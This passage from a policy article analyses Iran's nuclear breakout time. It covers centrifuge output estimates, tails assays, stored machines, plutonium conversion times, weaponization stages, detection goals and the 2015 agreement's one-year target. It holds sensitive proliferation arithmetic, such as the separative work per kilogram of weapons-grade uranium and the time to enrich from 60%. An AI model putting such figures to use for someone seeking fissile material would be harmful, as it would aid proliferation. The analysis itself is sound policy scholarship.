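| 1.0 (top of the American range) | 12 months |
| 1.3 (inferred from Salehi's statement) | 9 months |

Heinonen and Henderson's own estimate for the last case is seven or eight months. The division gives that figure only if it also includes the 1,044 machines that the agreement left installed but barred from enriching uranium.

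Brookings, a Washington think tank, defended the American figure in *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. It argued that Iran had little reason to hide what its machines could do, because it had wanted to build up a large stock quickly, and that years of operation were consistent with about 1 SWU. The US government also had its own set of IR-1s for testing such assumptions, according to a 2015 New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

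Newer machines have much shorter public records, and the range of estimates for them is wider. Iran rates the IR-6 at about 10 SWU a year. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses 6.6, the minimum each machine must have done to supply the rest of the Fordow enrichment plant in 2022. Goldston estimates 5.2 from IAEA data on groups of 175 machines. Using Iran's figure instead of Goldston's would roughly halve the calculated breakout time.

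Breakout time also depends on the tails, the concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste, because an operator who uses more uranium can finish sooner. Starting from 3.67% uranium, a plant that leaves 0.4% in the waste needs 27 kg of feed and 63 SWU for each kilogram of weapons-grade product. If it leaves 1.5%, it needs about 41 kg of feed but only 40 SWU. The second plant would finish in less than two-thirds of the time if its owner had the extra uranium. The Wisconsin Project's estimate of 1.6 months assumes tails of 1% as well as the smaller bomb. With 27.8 kg of product and tails of 0.4%, the same machines would take about three months.

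The formula omits start-up time. Centrifuges have to run for a while before operators can withdraw any product, and a plant that has been making reactor fuel needs some rearranging. Albright and Burkhard allow about two-thirds of a month for this in one of their cases. That delay is minor when enrichment takes a year, but 5,060 IR-1s could finish enriching 60% uranium in roughly five to eight days, so the preparations could take longer than the enrichment. Disagreements about output and tails then have little effect on the breakout estimate.

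Most published estimates are deliberately closer to the fastest plausible case than to the most likely one. Lincy and Milhollin call theirs a "minimum theoretical time", which assumes that every machine runs continuously at its assumed capacity, and they say the real time would probably be longer. Albright and Burkhard aim for a "credible worst-case estimate". They use computer simulations and Iranian operating data to allow for breakages and the inefficiency of real plants, because the bare formula gives times they consider implausibly short for Iran. However, they leave out many of the delays the programme has suffered, because they have no sound way to assign probabilities to such problems and Iran might do better than expected as well as worse.

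A worst-case estimate is a sensible basis for deciding how quickly to be ready, but it is a poor forecast. Worst-case estimates also vary. For February 2020, Albright and Burkhard's estimates ranged from 3.1 to 4.6 months, mainly because the IAEA had not published the exact enrichment level of the stock. For June 2020, the Arms Control Association reported estimates of three to six months.

### The centrifuges in storage

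The 2015 agreement cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 but did not require Iran to destroy the rest. Iran was to store about 12,000 IR-1s and 1,000 second-generation IR-2ms in a warehouse under constant IAEA surveillance. One of the sharpest disputes over the one-year breakout estimate was whether to count these stored centrifuges.

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the New York Times in June 2015 that the real breakout time under the deal would be about three months. The official calculation, he wrote, assumed that Iran would race for a bomb with 5,060 machines while some 14,000 others sat idle, which he called "laughable". Graham Allison and Gary Samore attacked the article in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, and Kuperman replied with his full arithmetic in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. It has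 three steps:

| Change to the official assumptions | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| A bomb needs 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium, not 27 kg | Falls from 12 months to 6 |
| Iran converts a sixth of its near-20% uranium back to gas and uses it as feed | Falls from 6 months to 4 |
| Iran reinstalls stored machines, starting with the 1,000 IR-2ms in the first two months | Falls from 4 months to 3 |

The stored centrifuges appear to account for only one of the nine months because Kuperman counted them last. The IR-2ms would have nearly doubled Iran's capacity. If they were added two months into a twelve-month breakout, the remaining ten months of work would take about five, for a total of seven.

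The Brookings reply accepted that Iran would use the stored machines, but objected that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of centrifuges takes a long time and that careless work wrecks them. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year, so even two years of rapid expansion had added fewer than 13,000. Brookings also opposed Kuperman's remedy of destroying the spare machines, because Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace worn-out centrifuges, whose legitimate business would have made a secret plant harder to spot.

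Iran could not have started 13,000 centrifuges at once, but even with gradual installation the breakout estimate falls below a full year. If Iran added IR-1s to the original 5,060 at the pace Brookings cites, about 450 a month, the simple calculation would give about nine months instead of twelve. Salehi claimed in 2016 that Iran could restore its old capacity within 45 days, and Heinonen thought it plausible that Iran could reinstall all the dismantled machines in that time. This would mean installing more than 10,000 centrifuges in six weeks, around fifteen times the pace Brookings cites, though Iran already had the machines, piping and electronics.

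Brookings, Allison and Samore also stressed that inspectors would notice such activity immediately. Kuperman replied that this was irrelevant, since the scenario was an open dash with the inspectors thrown out. He was right about the arithmetic, because detection doesn't slow centrifuges. Early detection affects how much of the breakout time other governments can use.

The other two steps in Kuperman's calculation are weaker. The final agreement capped Iran's enriched uranium at 300 kg of hexafluoride "or the equivalent in other chemical forms", which closed most of the loophole for solid material. Kuperman was right that a bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity of uranium, but Brookings answered that a government taking such a risk for its first weapon would want to be sure it worked. Halving the uranium per bomb would also halve the pre-deal breakout time, which officials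 put at two to three months. Kuperman compared a three-month figure that assumed the smaller amount of uranium with an official figure that assumed the larger one, which made the deal look almost worthless.

Albright and Burkhard later supplied details missing from the 2015 exchange. Their calculator gives 12.4 months for January 2016 if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, which they say was the US Department of Energy's assumption. If Iran also reinstalled the IR-2ms, the time drops to seven or eight months. So the official figure did include some stored machines, contrary to what Kuperman supposed, but it left out the thousand IR-2ms, which mattered most. Albright and Burkhard add that Energy Department officials acknowledged this in private, while supporters of the deal did not welcome public discussion of it. When Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, a group of IR-2ms was among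 the early machines it brought back into use. Seven or eight months looks like the better worst-case estimate. That is well short of a year but more than double Kuperman's three months.

The rate of installation matters more as the machines improve. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post, models a breakout month by month. It starts with the 2015 limits and each month adds two groups of about 170 IR-1s. Iran accumulates enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb by the end of the seventh month and needs just under two more months to enrich it to 90%. Rearranging the machines brings the total closer to a year. With machines of about 6 SWU and the installation rate Iran reached in 2025, about six groups a month, the total falls to four or five months. Even if Iran began with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months.

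That last result depends on Iran having enough centrifuges, or being able to make them fast enough, after years of reduced monitoring and damage to its factories. But it shows that caps on installed machines have a limit. The Washington think tank JINSA (2022) found the same problem when governments were discussing a return to the 2015 terms. Iran would have put 1,856 advanced centrifuges into storage. Together they had the capacity of almost 8,000 IR-1s, which was more capacity than Iran would have been allowed to operate. JINSA estimated the resulting breakout time at 6.5 months.

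### A different clock for plutonium

This calculation does not apply to plutonium, which needs no enrichment. A country that already holds 8 kg of separated plutonium (one significant quantity) has finished the slow steps, so its breakout time is zero under the definition used for uranium.

The useful measure for such a stock is what the IAEA calls conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion:

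| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

The agency assumes that the necessary plants exist, that the country has tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. The times therefore exclude how long a country without a reprocessing plant would need to build one. They also can't be compared directly with uranium breakout times, which end at enriched gas, not finished metal.

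The size of a plutonium stock has little effect on breakout time. A country with 80 kg of separated plutonium has enough for ten bombs, but it is no closer to its first than a country with 8 kg. Doubling a stock of low-enriched uranium, by contrast, can bring the first bomb much closer. If the plutonium does not exist yet, breakout time depends mainly on how fast the reactor can produce it. Brookings expected the reactor that Iran was building at Arak to produce one or two weapons' worth a year. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the breakout calculation left plutonium out because this reactor was still under construction.

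## What the calculation leaves out

A breakout calculation stops at weapons-grade uranium gas. To make a weapon, a country would still have to turn the gas into powder, make a metal core from the powder, combine the core with other components and fit the result to a delivery vehicle, according to the Arms Control Association's description of the work remaining for Iran.

### Building the weapon

US estimates of Iran's weaponization time cover only part of the work needed to build a nuclear missile warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service, they stop at an implosion device suitable for a test explosion. In such a device, a shell of high explosive squeezes the nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. The estimates exclude the further work of making a warhead small enough for a missile. In 2015, US intelligence thought the weaponization work for a test device would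 take Iran a year.

The table shows how much the total depends on the American assumption that Iran could do this work while it was still enriching uranium.

| Making the material (M) | Weapon work (W) | One after the other | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, as under the 2015 agreement | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 1 week, as in 2022 | 12 months | Just over 12 months | 12 months |
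| 1 week | 1 month, the shortest estimate Holdren reports | About 5 weeks | 1 month |

The choice of assumption matters most when the two jobs take about the same amount of time. In 2015 the estimate was either one year or two, depending on the assumption. By 2022 the choice hardly mattered, because weapon work took up nearly all the time.

Real projects fall between the two columns. Engineers can design a weapon and test its explosives without any enriched uranium, but they can't make the core until they have some. If W₁ is the time needed for the work they can do beforehand and W₂ is the time for the rest, the total is the longer of M and W₁, plus W₂. Under the IAEA's conversion times, the part of W₂ spent turning a pure compound of highly enriched uranium into metal parts would take a fully prepared country one to three weeks. Transport and final assembly would take additional time. A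 government that had secretly finished the W₁ work years earlier, and could enrich enough uranium in a week, might therefore be about a month from a device.

The Congressional Research Service takes IAEA reports to mean that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and adds that it may lack experience in making uranium metal. In April 2022 the State Department estimated that Iran would need about a year to build a weapon, allowing for such gaps and assuming the fastest reasonable way of closing them. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a much shorter time, "several months to produce an actual nuclear weapon", without explaining his assumptions. An Israeli assessment leaked in June 2020 had put Iran six months from having the material and about two years from having a bomb. Nobody can tell how far these officials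 disagreed without knowing whether each estimate was for a test device or a deliverable warhead.

Paying less attention to weapon work once made sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out that Iran's biggest technical hurdle was making fissile material, not weaponization. The intelligence agencies then thought that Iran would probably become able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. By 2022, because Iran had built up a large stock of enriched uranium, the step that breakout time measures had gone from the slowest part of the project to one of the fastest.

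### Secret plants

Breakout time covers only the plants that inspectors know about. In the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably use covert sites to make the uranium for a weapon. The estimate's key judgments, reprinted in the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, mention growing evidence of earlier covert conversion and enrichment work, which the agencies thought Iran had probably stopped in 2003. The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout "does not accurately measure" Iran's weapons capability, mainly citing the longstanding US view that Iran would prefer secret plants.

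Iran's main declared plant, at Natanz, is exposed to air strikes. According to a critique of the coming deal published in February 2015 by FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, Iran was unlikely to make much progress toward a bomb there. Iran would probably use Fordow, a smaller declared plant deep underground, and accept slower production for better protection. On this view, a government might rationally choose the route with the longer breakout time.

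Better centrifuges make a secret plant easier to hide because it needs fewer of them. About 770 to 970 IR-6s could do the work of the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran kept under the 2015 agreement, based on output estimates by Goldston and by Lincy and Milhollin. Outsiders would also need to know how many machines existed outside the declared plants. Heinonen warned before the agreement that Iran could have thousands of extra IR-2ms, or the parts for them, in places inspectors had not seen.

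Still, a secret plant needs uranium, and the declared stock is the obvious source. With 60% uranium, a single group of 175 IR-6s would be enough, and a hall for 175 machines is small and easy to hide. A cap on the declared stock therefore slows the secret route as well, unless the country has another source of uranium. This makes the breakout calculation more useful against secret plants than its critics sometimes admit, though it doesn't estimate how long the secret route would take.

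A country might also buy a weapon, or enough fissile material for one, from abroad. The 2007 estimate did not rule out that Iran had acquired either this way or would in the future. In that case, the number of centrifuges would not determine how soon the country could have a weapon.

### One bomb's worth

The Arms Control Association supported the 2015 agreement and FPRI's critic opposed it, but both question measuring breakout time only up to one significant quantity. A country with material for one bomb must either use it up in a test or rely on an untested weapon. FPRI's critic calls the official figure "nominal" breakout time and contrasts it with an "effective" time, which ends when the country has enough material to be reasonably sure of a deployable weapon. Material for two bombs would be enough only if the first test succeeded, and according to FPRI, North Korea's first two tests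 failed. The Arms Control Association adds that making material for several weapons takes longer and gives others more chance to notice.

How much longer three bombs take than one depends on the starting stock of uranium. Starting from natural uranium, the 5,060 IR-1s would need about one year to enrich enough for one bomb and about three years for three. Starting from a large enough stock of 60% uranium, they would need only about two to three and a half weeks for all three. The objection was strong in 2015, but it is much weaker for a country that has already done nearly all the enrichment.

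There is also a practical case for raising the alarm when a country has enough material for its first bomb. Enrichment takes place in large halls, but the Arms Control Association itself says the work that follows is easier to hide and harder to measure. Once the material has left the plant, governments that want to stop the project may have more trouble finding the target. The association worries, however, that if officials treat the first significant quantity as a deadline, they may feel bound to attack before it passes, even if a usable weapon is still a year or more away. An attack may then persuade the country that it needs a deterrent.

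### The decision to build

The Iranian case shows that judgments about a country's intentions can change greatly while judgments about its capability barely change. In May 2005 US intelligence agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, before the earlier assessment. Their estimates of Iran's capability were similar in both years. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to have a weapon before the early to middle 2010s, and in 2007 they expected it to be able to make enough uranium for one at some point between 2010 and 2015.

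According to the Carnegie Endowment, intentions are harder to judge than capabilities because very few people in a secret weapons programme know the real plans, and foreign agencies can rarely get near them. Information about capabilities is much easier to collect.

According to the 2007 estimate, only a political decision could keep Iran from eventually producing nuclear weapons, and such a decision was "inherently reversible". The estimate also found that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits rather than rushing to build a weapon regardless of the consequences. Breakout time does not measure how leaders weigh that choice. It fell from about twelve months to between three and six in little over a year after May 2019. During that period, Iran notified the inspectors of each step it took and, according to the Arms Control Association, showed no sign of having decided to build a bomb.

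Intention is not a better guide than capability, because a reassuring judgment about what a country wants can draw attention away from what it is becoming able to do. This happened when President Bush released the key judgments of the 2007 estimate on Iran, and the news of the halted weapons programme overshadowed the rest. According to the CIA's account, the drafters failed to state clearly that Iran's pace towards a weapon depended on how quickly it accumulated fissile material, and Iran was still enriching uranium. By Bush's account, support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China.

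### From danger signals to timely warning

A six-month breakout time is much more alarming if nobody would notice the attempt for five months than if inspectors would report it the next day. The number is useful mainly because it helps show how much warning other governments would have, an idea nearly as old as nuclear weapons.

In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a study for the American representative on the United Nations atomic energy commission, said that any system of safeguards must give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" if a nation took steps towards atomic warfare. The signals had to come early enough for other nations to respond, alone or together.

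The study's members began by looking for an inspection system that could do this, but decided unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough. As long as nations made fissile material themselves, much of the work for peaceful and military purposes would be identical. One gaseous diffusion plant, the type of enrichment plant then in use, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also fall behind the technology, because *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that nobody can look intelligently for a process whose principle they have never heard of. The members wanted to bar nations from carrying out the dangerous activities themselves. If no nation may run an enrichment plant, finding one is a clear warning, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for, as they do where enrichment is lawful.

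Governments did not adopt that plan, but the idea of warning later became a legal test in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act set rules for countries that wanted to reprocess fuel supplied by the United States or used in American-supplied reactors. Under the U.S. Code section *Subsequent arrangements*, officials may approve reprocessing at a new plant only if they judge that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion, well before the country could turn the material into an explosive device. For plants that had already handled power-reactor fuel, officials need only try to secure comparable conditions.

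Greenberg (2019) reports in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* that John Glenn, one of the senators behind the act, told the Senate that no part of it mattered more for preventing proliferation than the timely warning standard. Greenberg distinguishes this standard from the IAEA's aim of "timely detection", which means finding a diversion within the time needed to convert the material. An inspector who finds a diversion on the last day meets the IAEA's aim, but too late for the warning to be useful.

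Officials soon disagreed about whether timely warning was a technical matter. Glenn's adviser Leonard Weiss held that it was essentially technical and meant comparing how fast a country could convert the material with how fast the United States would find out. Congress's auditors did not go quite that far, but they called the estimate of conversion time crucial. The Reagan administration took a much looser view when it submitted a new agreement with Japan in 1987, considering Japan's industry and science, its stocks of nuclear material, and political and trade indicators together. Greenberg objects that the law already requires a general judgment of proliferation risk, so a warning test that weighs the same political factors would add nothing to it.

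That reading of the statute is persuasive, but a strictly technical test would have counted against almost any plutonium stock in a country without nuclear weapons, including those of close allies. By the IAEA's figures, a prepared country can turn separated plutonium into weapon parts in days or weeks. The Japanese agreement instead gave advance consent for some thirty years of reprocessing, including at plants that did not yet exist. The auditors said nobody could be confident of timely warning over such a period. A Senate attempt to block the agreement failed by 53 votes to 30. In a speech printed as *America's Sensitive Nuclear Technology*, Glenn (1995) complained that successive administrations had made timely warning "virtually meaningless".

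### How quickly inspectors aim to notice

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and states that it should roughly match the conversion time. The agency turned this into three goals for countries where it had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
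|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Every detection goal is at or above the top of the range for conversion time. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts in ten days, and inspectors could discover the loss nearly three weeks after that and still meet their goal. Transport and assembly might leave a little time, but the goals do not guarantee the advance warning that the 1978 act required.

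Inspectors' goal of detecting diverted low-enriched uranium within one year is also a poor match for breakout time in a country with a large centrifuge plant. Iran's breakout time was three months or less in late 2015, so a one-year goal would have been useless there. This is one reason the 2015 agreement added its own inspection terms.

Detection is also probabilistic. For checks that compare a plant's records with measurements of its material, the 2001 glossary defines a 90% chance of finding a diversion as "high" and a 20% chance as "low". Measurements are never exact, so inspectors cannot investigate every discrepancy. They usually set the false alarm rate at 5% or less. The IAEA has since moved towards setting the frequency and intensity of its checks country by country. It allows longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared activity, which saves effort but relies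 on that finding being right.

### When a breakout time is long enough

The requirement behind all these standards can be written as an inequality:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Warning time is breakout time minus the time it takes to detect the breakout. Other governments must decide on a response and carry it out within that time, or the country will complete its breakout first. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two countries, with the same governments responding to both.

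| Invented figures, in months | Country A, poor inspection | Country B, good inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 12 | 4 |
| Time to detect | 10 | 0.5 |
| Warning time | 2 | 3.5 |
| Time to decide | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Time to act | 1 | 1 |
| Time to spare | −0.5 | 1 |

Country A has three times the breakout time of country B but is more dangerous, because it would finish two weeks before anyone could stop it. Detecting A's breakout in five months instead of ten would leave 4.5 months to spare, even if A kept all its centrifuges. In this simple calculation, detecting a breakout a month sooner has the same effect as adding a month to the breakout time.

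The calculation has to be done separately for each route. A country might do better with a secret plant that needs two years to produce a bomb's worth of material, if outsiders would take longer than that to find it. American and IAEA officials said both before and after the 2015 agreement took effect that they were confident of detecting a breakout at either declared or secret plants. The record gives less reason for confidence about detecting weapon work. Critics of the 2007 estimate asked how soon the agencies would notice a restart if they had needed four years to notice the halt. The council that produced the estimate was also unsure that it would find out quickly.

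Even at declared plants, inspectors may notice something odd without recognising it as a breakout. FPRI's critic compares two hypothetical agreements that each achieve a one-year breakout time. The first makes a country ship its low-enriched uranium abroad. The country can begin its breakout by claiming that the conversion plant has broken down or that transport is late, and its stock grows while others wait for the problem to be fixed. The second allows very few centrifuges, so the country has to install new ones to shorten its breakout time, which is much harder to explain away. The second agreement would probably give more warning, even though the calculated breakout time is the same.

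The time to decide also depends on that ambiguity. Moving equipment into Fordow would break an agreement, but FPRI's critic doubts that foreign governments would go to war over it. The time to act depends on the response. The same critic estimates that the United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants as thoroughly as they could. Sanctions and negotiation take much longer, so the usual argument for a one-year breakout time is that it allows time for a peaceful response.

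FPRI's critic rejects this argument on the grounds that a government that has begun an open race for a bomb is unlikely to be talked out of it halfway, and that the prospect of immediate attack might do more to stop it from starting. This is a reasonable doubt about diplomacy during a breakout, but a weaker argument against having more time. Governments can use the extra months to check whether an alarm is false, and they need not wait if it is real. A short breakout time may force them to choose between bombing on doubtful evidence and accepting the risk.

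Using breakout time on the left side of the inequality is also debatable. Anyone confident of finding and stopping weapon work could use the total time to a weapon instead, which would have added most of a year in Iran's case, by American figures for 2022. Breakout time is the cautious choice because it excludes the time after the material exists, when the project is harder to follow.

### Why officials used the number anyway

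American officials knew that breakout time was a stand-in. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout had been "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the negotiations, and a framework for bargaining over technical limits on enrichment. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time for an international response. This is the same as the warning argument, and the year was chosen to cover the whole right-hand side of the inequality.

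The strongest argument for the breakout estimate is that negotiators could use it. They could trade centrifuges against kilograms of uranium, calculate how many months each concession added or removed, and write limits that inspectors could check. Negotiators could not set a similar limit on Iran's intentions or count plants that nobody had found. Much of the relevant intelligence on weapon work was secret, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the breakout estimate was unclassified, so the two sides and the public could argue about the same figure.

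The State Department official also called the one-year figure helpful in "selling" the agreement and said it had become an important political yardstick. Gary Samore, formerly Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, said negotiators needed it to sell the deal to Congress and American allies. FPRI's critic thought this had distorted the talks by drawing attention away from Fordow, a full count of Iran's centrifuges, and limits on research into better ones. All three affect how early others would detect a breakout or how well they could stop it, and an agreement could meet the one-year target while handling any of them badly.

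## The one-year target in the 2015 Iran agreement

In April 2014 US Secretary of State John Kerry told a Senate committee that Iran's breakout time was about two months. The press had reported that negotiators might aim for six to twelve months. Kerry would not confirm a target but said that even this range would be significantly more than two months, according to the excerpts in Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014). FPRI records that he later repeatedly pledged to reach a breakout time of at least a year.

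Iran and the six powers settled the outline of an agreement in April 2015. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* said the agreement would extend Iran's breakout time from two to three months to at least a year, for at least ten years. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and one of the chief negotiators, called one year an "absolute, unshakeable requirement" four days later in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015). He said the Americans could accept small changes to the uranium stock and the number of centrifuges as long as the calculated breakout time was still a year.

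For decades before the Iran talks, analysts had estimated how long a country would need to build a bomb, but they had mostly used these estimates as forecasts or warnings. In the talks, American officials chose the one-year target first and then looked for limits that would achieve it. The article *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* even treats breakout time as a creation of the negotiations.

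### Why a year

Wolfsthal justified the one-year goal as allowing time for an international response. The goal applied to the fissile material rather than the finished weapon because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal*, the later work would be harder for other governments to detect and disrupt. Neither reason explains why twelve months would be enough but nine would not.

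Robert Menendez, who chaired the Senate committee, told Kerry in 2014 that sanctions had always needed at least six months to become enforceable, and longer still to enforce. On those figures, imposing and enforcing new sanctions could take the whole year. Menendez expected a lead of six to twelve months to leave a president to choose between accepting a nuclear-armed Iran and using force.

Kerry replied that sanctions would not be decisive once Iran was openly racing to build a bomb, and that the United States would probably respond immediately. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for a full year of breakout time, which would then be useful only for verifying a warning and winning other governments' support before anyone used force.

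The one-year figure was also easy to explain, and the State Department told the Congressional Research Service that it had helped sell the agreement. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, published three days after the agreement, concedes that reasonable people could doubt whether a breakout was a realistic enough risk to base policy on. It still presents the longer breakout time as one of the most compelling arguments for the deal.

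### What each limit changed

The European External Action Service's *Annex I* lists the agreement's nuclear limits in numbers of centrifuges, kilograms, percentages and years. The word "breakout" does not appear in it. Iran promised to observe these limits, and the one-year figure was the other side's estimate of how long breakout would take under them.

| Limit | Duration | Input it changed |
|---|---|---|
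| 6,104 installed centrifuges, with 5,060 enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years; 15 for the 1,044 at Fordow | Number of machines |
| Only IR-1s may produce enriched uranium | 10 years | Output of each machine |
| 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years | Enrichment work already stored |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | Work stored in each kilogram |
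| Only small-scale testing of advanced centrifuges | 10 years, loosening after 8½ | Output of future machines |
| Redesigned Arak reactor | No end date | Plutonium produced |
| Export of Arak's used fuel | Lifetime of the reactor | Plutonium within Iran's reach |
| Extra inspection | Mostly 15 to 25 years | None; it shortened the time to detect a breakout |

Moniz stressed that the one-year breakout time depended on the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level together, and the formula for enrichment work shows why. Before the agreement Iran was enriching with about 9,900 IR-1s, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the agreement from Harvard's Belfer Center, and it had far more low-enriched uranium than one bomb requires. The next table gives the time to one significant quantity, assuming that each centrifuge does 1 SWU a year and the tails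 contain 0.4% uranium-235.

| Centrifuges enriching | Ample stock of 3.67% uranium | 300 kg of 3.67% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 2.1 months | 4.8 months |
| 5,060 | 4.2 months | 9.4 months |

Either cap alone roughly doubles the breakout time, and the two together more than quadruple it. The result still falls short of a year because the formula describes an ideal plant. The official estimate allowed for the actual arrangement of the centrifuges at Natanz, which was better suited to producing reactor fuel than weapons-grade uranium. The annex required Iran to keep that arrangement for ten years.

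The cap on enrichment level mattered just as much. If Iran had held its 300 kg at 20% instead of 3.67%, it would have had more than enough for one bomb, and 5,060 IR-1s could have finished the enrichment in about five weeks. Iran had some near-20% uranium in oxide form. The annex required Iran to turn this into fuel plates for a research reactor, send it abroad or dilute it, and for 15 years banned any plant for converting the plates or scrap back into gas.

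The limits on advanced centrifuges were meant to stop the breakout time from falling later, and had little effect on it at the start. Iran had to dismantle a group of 164 IR-2m centrifuges and another of 164 IR-4s. It could continue testing its two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, but only in small numbers and without keeping any enriched uranium. It could test up to 30 machines of each model only after eight and a half years.

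The redesign of the Arak reactor lengthened the time needed to produce enough plutonium for a weapon from months to years. Brookings had expected the original design to produce one or two weapons' worth a year. According to the figures in the annex, a full core of the new design would contain about 1.1 kg of plutonium after a cycle of roughly 250 days, and only 78% of it would be plutonium-239. The reactor would have to run continuously for about five years to produce 8 kg. Iran would not be able to keep the plutonium, because it had to export the used fuel, normally within a year of unloading, and could not reprocess any for 15 years. It also had to fill the old reactor vessel with concrete. Brookings argued that Iran could not have another reactor like the original before 2035, since it would need years to build one after the ban on such reactors ended.

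Inspections made it possible to detect a breakout sooner, which left more time to respond without changing the breakout time itself. For 15 years, inspectors could visit Natanz daily and continuously monitor the stored centrifuges. They could also track the rotating parts of centrifuges for 20 years and uranium concentrate for 25. This tracking was aimed at secret enrichment plants, which would need both centrifuges and uranium.

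The annex gave Iran and the inspectors 14 days to settle a request for access to an undeclared site, a commission of the parties 7 more to advise, and Iran another 3 to comply. Critics said that 24 days was long enough to remove evidence. Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal*, by a former American negotiator, accepts this for small-scale work without nuclear material. It also reports supporters' reply that Iran could not hide an enrichment plant in that time, and that inspectors would have a good chance of finding traces of uranium afterwards. Moniz described the delay as very short compared with a year. Twenty-four days is about 7% of a one-year breakout time, but longer than a three-week one.

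The annex also indefinitely banned several kinds of weapon work, such as computer simulations of nuclear explosions, and banned work on uranium metal for 15 years. These bans could lengthen the weaponization time.

### Trading centrifuges for uranium

The target let negotiators weigh limits on centrifuges against limits on enriched uranium. The United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to FPRI. At that limit, the simple formula gives a breakout time of 14 months even if Iran had all the 3.67% uranium it needed, so a one-year target would not have required a cap on the stock. Iran insisted on keeping many more centrifuges, and with 5,060, a one-year breakout time depended heavily on the 300 kg limit on the stock. Experts from the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories evaluated technical proposals throughout the talks, according to The Iran Primer.

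RealClearWorld's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014) argued that Iran would almost certainly build its weapon through a secret programme, and that the United States should compromise more on centrifuge numbers to gain greater transparency. A fixed one-year target left little room for that bargain, because extra centrifuges would have shortened the breakout time and extra inspection would not have lengthened it.

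Even so, the breakout target did not displace inspection from the agreement, as the final text contained far more inspection than the target required. The target probably had a larger effect on public debate. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy (2015) observed that arguments about what made a good deal had focused mainly on Iran's declared production of fissile material.

Moniz's defence of the terms for Fordow shows how the target shaped judgments about the site. President Obama had said in 2013 that Iran did not need a fortified underground plant for a peaceful programme. When a reporter asked why Fordow would stay open, Moniz answered that the objective had been to make sure it was not a breakout pathway, and that it would contain no fissile material. His answer was consistent with the breakout calculation, in which a plant with no uranium contributes nothing. But the calculation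 left out the plant's depth, which would also matter to a government planning for a bombing campaign.

### Critics of the clock

In February 2015, before the outline agreement, the Foreign Policy Research Institute listed seven problems with the planned one-year breakout time. The final agreement in July addressed some of them.

| FPRI's objection | Terms of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Material for one bomb is the wrong finishing line | No change; the estimate still ended there |
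| Iran could quickly reconnect centrifuges that it had merely disconnected | Spare machines and their pipework went into monitored storage, intact |
| Nobody has a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges | Iran had to list all their main rotating parts, and inspectors could count them |
| Iran could simply stop giving up surplus low-enriched uranium | Iran had to dilute or sell everything above 300 kg, so the risk remained |
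| Iran could easily reverse a cap on output that relied on slower machines or less gas | The cap applied to the number of machines |
| A breakout under attack could succeed only at Fordow | No enrichment or uranium there for 15 years, but 1,044 centrifuges stayed |
| Extra time will not make diplomacy work during a breakout | No change |

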